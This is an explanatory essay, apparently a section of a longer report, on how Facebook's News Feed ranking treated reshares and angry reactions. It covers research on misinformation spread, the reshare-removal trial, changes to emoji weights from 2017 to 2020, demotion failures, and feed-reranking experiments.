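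A tree can grow in breadth or in depth. If a celebrity's Page posts a video and 1,000 followers reshare it directly, the tree has 1,000 reshares but a depth of only one. If a few friends reshare a post, then a few of their friends reshare it from them, the tree may reach the same size through many steps. Most content that reached large audiences spread through Pages. Misinformation spread much more through long, narrow chains between users, even when González-Bailón and colleagues compared trees of the same size.

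This supports the 2019 depth study, but the false posts spread more slowly than others, and on average fewer people saw them. Individual users started 89% of the trees with false posts, and around 1% of users accounted for most reshares of misinformation. False posts from Pages were much rarer. But among false posts with at least 100 reshares, 10.6% of those from Pages reached 100,000 views, compared with 2.7% of those from users.

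González-Bailón and colleagues think Facebook's own rules were the simplest explanation for the long chains. Facebook reduced the visibility of later posts from Pages that received two "strikes" from fact-checkers within 90 days, and from groups that received three. Users did not face the same penalty, so people who wanted to spread false stories had a reason to do it through their own profiles, where posts travel from friend to friend.

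That programme began in 2018, so it may also have affected the 2019 figures. If it did, some misinformation spread through deep reshares because Facebook had made it harder to broadcast through Pages, and limiting deep reshares might have pushed some of it elsewhere again. Facebook extended the penalties to users in May 2021. González-Bailón and colleagues suggest checking whether misinformation trees became shallower afterwards, which would be a strong test of their explanation.

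Views of widely reshared false posts fell from around 50 million a day in July to almost none just before the election. Facebook introduced emergency "break the glass" measures in October, including one against viral misinformation, and the number of large misinformation trees rose again in December as it withdrew them. But the decline had begun months before October, and the researchers suspect that Facebook made other changes it did not disclose. Their data are observational, so they cannot say how much each measure contributed.

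### A trial without reshares

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, tested a stricter limit than any Facebook's staff had proposed. For three months around the same election, they removed every reshare, at any depth, from the feeds of a random group of American users who had agreed to take part. These users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They also clicked and reacted less, and knew less about the news. Neither their political attitudes nor their level of polarization changed detectably.

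This result is compatible with the evidence on misinformation. González-Bailón and colleagues studied how false posts spread, while Guess and colleagues studied how removing all reshares affects people. A person can see a false post without believing it, or may have believed it already. Reshares also carry much accurate news, which would explain why users without them knew less. Because a small minority does most of the resharing of misinformation, an average across all participants could hide larger effects on a few.

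The trial's timing may also have reduced the effect of removing reshares. According to R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?*, the trial ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. González-Bailón and colleagues date the first period of intensive emergency measures from 9 October to 10 December, about two-thirds of that time. The comparison group therefore spent most of the trial on a version of Facebook with unusually little viral misinformation.

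The result may also understate the effect of a change for everyone. Suppose a rumour gets 100 views at depth zero, and resharing produces another 100 at each further depth. Facebook then changes its ranking so that each round of resharing produces a fifth fewer views. If the change applies to everyone, the rumour gets 80 views at depth one, 64 at depth two and about 51 at depth three. If it applies to only one user in a hundred, those users see about a fifth fewer copies at every depth, because everyone else keeps resharing at the old rate. At depth three, a small trial would therefore show a 20% reduction, while a full launch would produce a 49% reduction.

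The same arithmetic applies to the 1% groups in the Big Levers plan. For the same reason, a trial would also understate the losses from a full launch, such as fewer comments or less exposure to accurate news. People could also respond to a permanent limit in ways that weaken it, for example by copying a rumour into a new post, which starts again at depth zero. A trial on individuals captures little of this. Facebook could learn more by changing ranking for a whole country, as it did in Ethiopia, but then it would have to separate the effect of ranking from everything else that happened there.

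The trial gives good reason to doubt that cutting reshares from one person's feed for three months would change that person's politics. It provides much less evidence about whether years of rewarding reshares changed what everyone posted and saw.

### Political posts since 2021

Facebook's August 2021 tests resembled the change Stepanov had proposed sixteen months earlier, but they covered only political content, and reducing misinformation was not the only motive. Hagey and Horwitz describe the tests as part of a broader effort to show users less politics. Facebook began that effort in response to user surveys, after critics attacked the company over its use by people who disputed the 2020 election result and organised protests before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021.

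Reducing political content in general is a blunter measure than ignoring predicted shares, because it affects a dull but accurate budget report as well as a rumour that thousands of people will pass on. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* records critics' worry that people who saw less news would be easier to mislead. News knowledge fell among users without reshares, which suggests that the worry was reasonable.

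In January 2025 Meta stopped holding back civic content and began returning it to users' feeds. Facebook could show people more political posts from the accounts they follow without bringing back the old practice of ranking posts higher if they were likely to be reshared widely.

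## Angry reactions: what Facebook found and when it changed the weight

Zuckerberg turned down a wider limit on reshares in April 2020, but later that year Facebook stopped counting the angry emoji in a post's favour. It had been giving posts extra points for that emoji for about three years, since before MSI.

### The weight from 2017 to 2020

In 2016 Facebook added five reactions to the like button: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". From 2017, according to The Washington Post, Facebook's ranking system counted each one as five likes. Staff reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and signalled a stronger feeling than tapping "like". Facebook also tended to give high weights to new features it wanted people to use. In public, the company said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

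Early on, an employee asked colleagues whether the weight would give News Feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" (Nieman Lab, 2021). The employee explained that a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes from friends, while a story about a political fight would get angry emojis and therefore more distribution. Colleagues answered that it was possible.

Facebook then lowered the weight in three steps. The figures are in likes:

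| Date | Angry | Love |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

CBS News omits the 2018 cut to four and, citing a January 2020 memo, reports that the weight fell straight from five to 1.5. But a researcher's report from December 2019 gave the current weight as four, which supports the Post's account. The last change may have taken effect slightly later than September, since Metz describes an internal post of 15 September that announced it for around 1 October. In July, staff had asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable", so they were also considering how the number would look to outsiders.

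The 2017 start makes it harder to blame the January 2018 change alone. If an angry reaction was already worth five likes, MSI did not introduce that reward, and the weight fell during MSI's first year. But MSI did make the points part of a company-wide goal and gave much larger rewards to comments and reshares. Angrier posts after January 2018 could have come from those rewards, or from publishers who were still learning how the emoji weight benefited them. Facebook may also have introduced the weight only weeks before Zuckerberg's announcement, since the employee asked about it in late 2017, when Facebook was preparing MSI.

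### What staff found and proposed in 2019

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality civic news, civic misinformation, civic toxicity, health misinformation and anti-vaccine content than on other civic and health posts. In a November 2019 memo quoted by CBS News, a researcher found the same pattern for shares and "haha" reactions.

Angry reactions were more frequent on bad posts, but this does not mean that most posts that make people angry are bad. Suppose 50 of 1,000 civic posts are misinformation and draw 30 angry reactions each, while the others draw 10 each. Angry reactions are then three times as frequent on misinformation, but 9,500 of the 11,000 still go to the other posts. Some of those posts might report a real injustice. One employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that posts that made people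 angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes.

In a message-board discussion in April 2019, staff also wrote that political figures had "weaponized" the angry reaction, but they acknowledged that they did not have much evidence yet.

The emoji were ambiguous too. Zuckerberg once told a user who wanted a dislike button to use the angry face instead, but doing so would have led Facebook to show similar posts more often. The meaning of "haha" varied by country, and in Myanmar people took it as an insult on a post that was not meant to be funny, according to a note described by Metz.

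Employees proposed several remedies. In April 2019 Facebook introduced a way to demote posts that drew a disproportionate number of angry reactions, but the Post could not establish where the company used it or whether it worked. A proposal from July would have cut several reactions to the value of a like or to zero. Late in the year, another proposal would have kept "love" and "sad" worth four likes each because they were safer. Its supporters argued that changing a few weights would be easier than building a system to recognise toxic comments and would raise "fewer policy concerns".

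Facebook dropped the plan for a worldwide change at the last minute. The plan required senior managers to accept different weights for different reactions, and some staff were uneasy about Facebook judging which emotions deserved more reach. "The voice of caution won out," an employee later wrote. Later proposals to lower the weight of the angry reaction or remove its button also failed.

Facebook had reason to be cautious about weighting anger below love, because doing so will sometimes bury justified complaints. But counting every reaction as four likes helped a false story that enraged people overtake a true one that people merely liked. In early 2020, Facebook compromised by cutting the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes, which reduced the reward for anger without ranking the emotions against each other.

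Facebook eventually treated the angry reaction differently from the others because its researchers found that users consistently disliked getting it on their posts, whether from friends or strangers. This was a much easier argument to make inside Facebook, because the company had adopted MSI partly to encourage people to post more, and angry reactions were likely to discourage them.

### What happened at zero

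When Facebook set the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence". According to one document, users' activity did not change. If that is right, Facebook did not have to choose between reducing this content and keeping users active, a trade-off it had debated for more than a year.

This result comes closer to showing amplification than the 2019 finding does, because it describes how the feed changed when the weight changed. However, the Post doesn't report how large the reductions were or how the test was designed. If the test had no randomly chosen comparison group, other changes could explain the reductions. In the same set of changes, Facebook raised the weight of "love" and stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes. It also began its emergency measures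 for the US election in October 2020, just after the planned launch.

A leaked memo may contain the missing details. Gizmodo's list of published documents includes one titled "Using p(anger) to Reduce the Impact Angry Reactions Have on Ranking Levers". Cameron and colleagues describe it as an internal test of reducing the effect of angry reactions on ranking and demotions. "P(anger)" presumably means the predicted probability that a viewer will react angrily. Their description includes no results and does not show that the reported reductions came from this test.

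Even a well-designed test of the last step, which cut the weight from 1.5 to zero, would have measured only part of the effect. The weight had originally been 5, so this step removed less than a third of the original reward. It also left some reward for anger in place, because angry comments still counted as comments.

### Whether so rare a reaction could matter

Critics of the Post's article thought it greatly exaggerated the importance of the angry emoji. Reason (2021) and Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the headline about "five points for anger" did not convey that Facebook had given every reaction the same weight. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, added that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love had far more influence on which posts Facebook promoted.

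The numbers support the critics on this point. A Facebook document from 2020 put weekly use at 429 million angry reactions, 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. At the original five points for each reaction, the totals would be:

- angry: 429 million × 5 = 2.1 billion points
- love: 11 billion × 5 = 55 billion points
- likes: 63 billion × 1 = 63 billion points

Angry reactions account for about 1.8% of these points. Their share of all the points Facebook counted would be even smaller, because this sum leaves out comments, reshares and the other reactions. So Facebook's ranking did not depend mainly on angry reactions.

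But ranking compares posts with one another, and angry reactions were not spread evenly across posts. Imagine a feed with 100 candidates. Ninety-eight are family posts with 60 likes and 10 loves each, which gives each post 110 points. The other two are political posts with 40 likes and 20 angry reactions each, which gives each 140 points. Angry reactions again account for only 1.8% of all the points in this feed, yet the two political posts rank first and second. If the angry weight were zero, they would have 40 points each and rank last.

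The example shows that a small share of the points can decide the order, but not how often this happened on Facebook. That depends on how concentrated the angry reactions were, which the weekly totals don't measure. The best available reason to think it happened often enough to matter is the improvement Facebook's data scientists found when the angry reaction's weight was set to zero.

### Why demotions could fail

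Facebook could in principle have demoted the bad posts that the weights promoted instead of changing the weights. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that demotion sometimes failed because ranking scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts scored as high as a billion.

A typical demotion cut a post's score in half, so demotions were weakest against the posts that ranking had promoted most. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. Halving moves a post below a competitor only if it started with less than twice the competitor's score. For example, if the competing posts score 400, a demotion takes a harmful post from 600 to 300 and below its competitors, but a post with a billion points still has 500 million and stays at the top.

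The angry emoji alone can't account for a score of a billion, and the Post does not break down how any post reached that score. Some other weights were much larger. Facebook had given live video a weight of up to 600, which, according to one document, contributed to the "ultra-rapid virality" of several low-quality videos. The company capped that weight at 60 after the Capitol riot.

Lars Backstrom, who ran News Feed ranking, replied that "like any optimization, there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited", and said this was why the company had an integrity team to find and reduce the problems. He was right that any system that rewards a measurable target can be exploited, whatever weights it uses. But this is a weaker defence of how Facebook handled the angry reaction. Integrity staff had found the problem and proposed an easy fix in 2019, and the company put it off until autumn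 2020.

### News engagement before and after the changes

Outside researchers cannot rerun Facebook's tests, but they can look for signs of the changes in public links. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,231 popular US news domains from January 2017 to December 2020. It combines ratings of each domain's political leaning and reliability with Facebook's counts of views, clicks and reactions, which the company grouped by users' estimated politics and altered slightly to protect privacy.

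Per view, the most liberal and most conservative users engaged more than moderates did. The gap was largest for angry reactions, smaller for comments, and smallest for shares. Fraxanet and colleagues think this could start a feedback loop, even if no user becomes angrier or more extreme. A higher weight on comments promotes posts that strong partisans comment on. These users tend to read more extreme outlets and, on the conservative side, less reliable ones, so those outlets become more visible and get more comments.

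The 2018 figures fit that account fairly well. Engagement with news had fallen throughout 2017 and began to rise after Facebook introduced MSI. The gap between the outlets that liberals and conservatives clicked on and the share of clicks going to low-quality domains both grew moderately, then declined gradually until early 2020.

Facebook reduced the weight of reshares in early 2020, and engagement fell, as one would expect. But the ideological gap grew sharply, and the share of clicks going to low-quality news rose again to about 30%. News consumption got worse while the angry weight was also falling, which needs explaining if that weight was the main cause of the problem. Fraxanet and colleagues suggest that reducing the weight of reshares made comments relatively more important, and comments come disproportionately from partisans. The pandemic began at the same time, though, and could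 have changed what people read under any ranking. The researchers do not claim to have separated these causes, and they caution that a small group of very active users may have produced much of the trend.

### Whether ranking changes how people feel

Facebook's findings about angry reactions cover which posts people saw and which reaction button they pressed, not whether a different ranking would make people feel less angry. The best experiments on that question come from researchers who reranked feeds without a platform's help.

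Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, recruited 1,256 American users of X, formerly Twitter, who installed a browser extension. A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. For a week, the extension moved these posts down some participants' feeds and added them to others', while comparison groups kept their normal feeds. In short surveys shown among the posts, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more reported about 5 points more. In a survey after the experiment, emotions did not differ significantly, although feelings towards the other party had shifted by 2 to 2.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

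This is good evidence that ranking can affect anger while people are scrolling. It is only indirect evidence about Facebook, because the experiment covered X alone and selected posts by their content, whereas Facebook changed how much a reaction counted in ranking. The reduction was also drastic, removing 91% of the hostile posts people would otherwise have seen. Hostile political posts on X drew no more engagement than milder political ones, which counts against the idea that ranking by engagement must favour hostility.

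*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared normal ranking on Facebook, X and Reddit with five alternatives among 9,386 people using desktop computers, over six months around the 2024 US election. Some alternatives promoted posts likely to appeal across party lines, and one added reliable news. Averaged over all five, hostility between supporters of rival parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small change equal to about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day, and well-being did not change detectably.

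Each participant's extension reranked all three platforms at once, so the fall in polarization can't be attributed to the reranking of Facebook alone. The extension did not work in mobile apps, so part of participants' social media use was unaffected. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if platforms adopt such rankings for everyone, but a trial on individual users could not test that.
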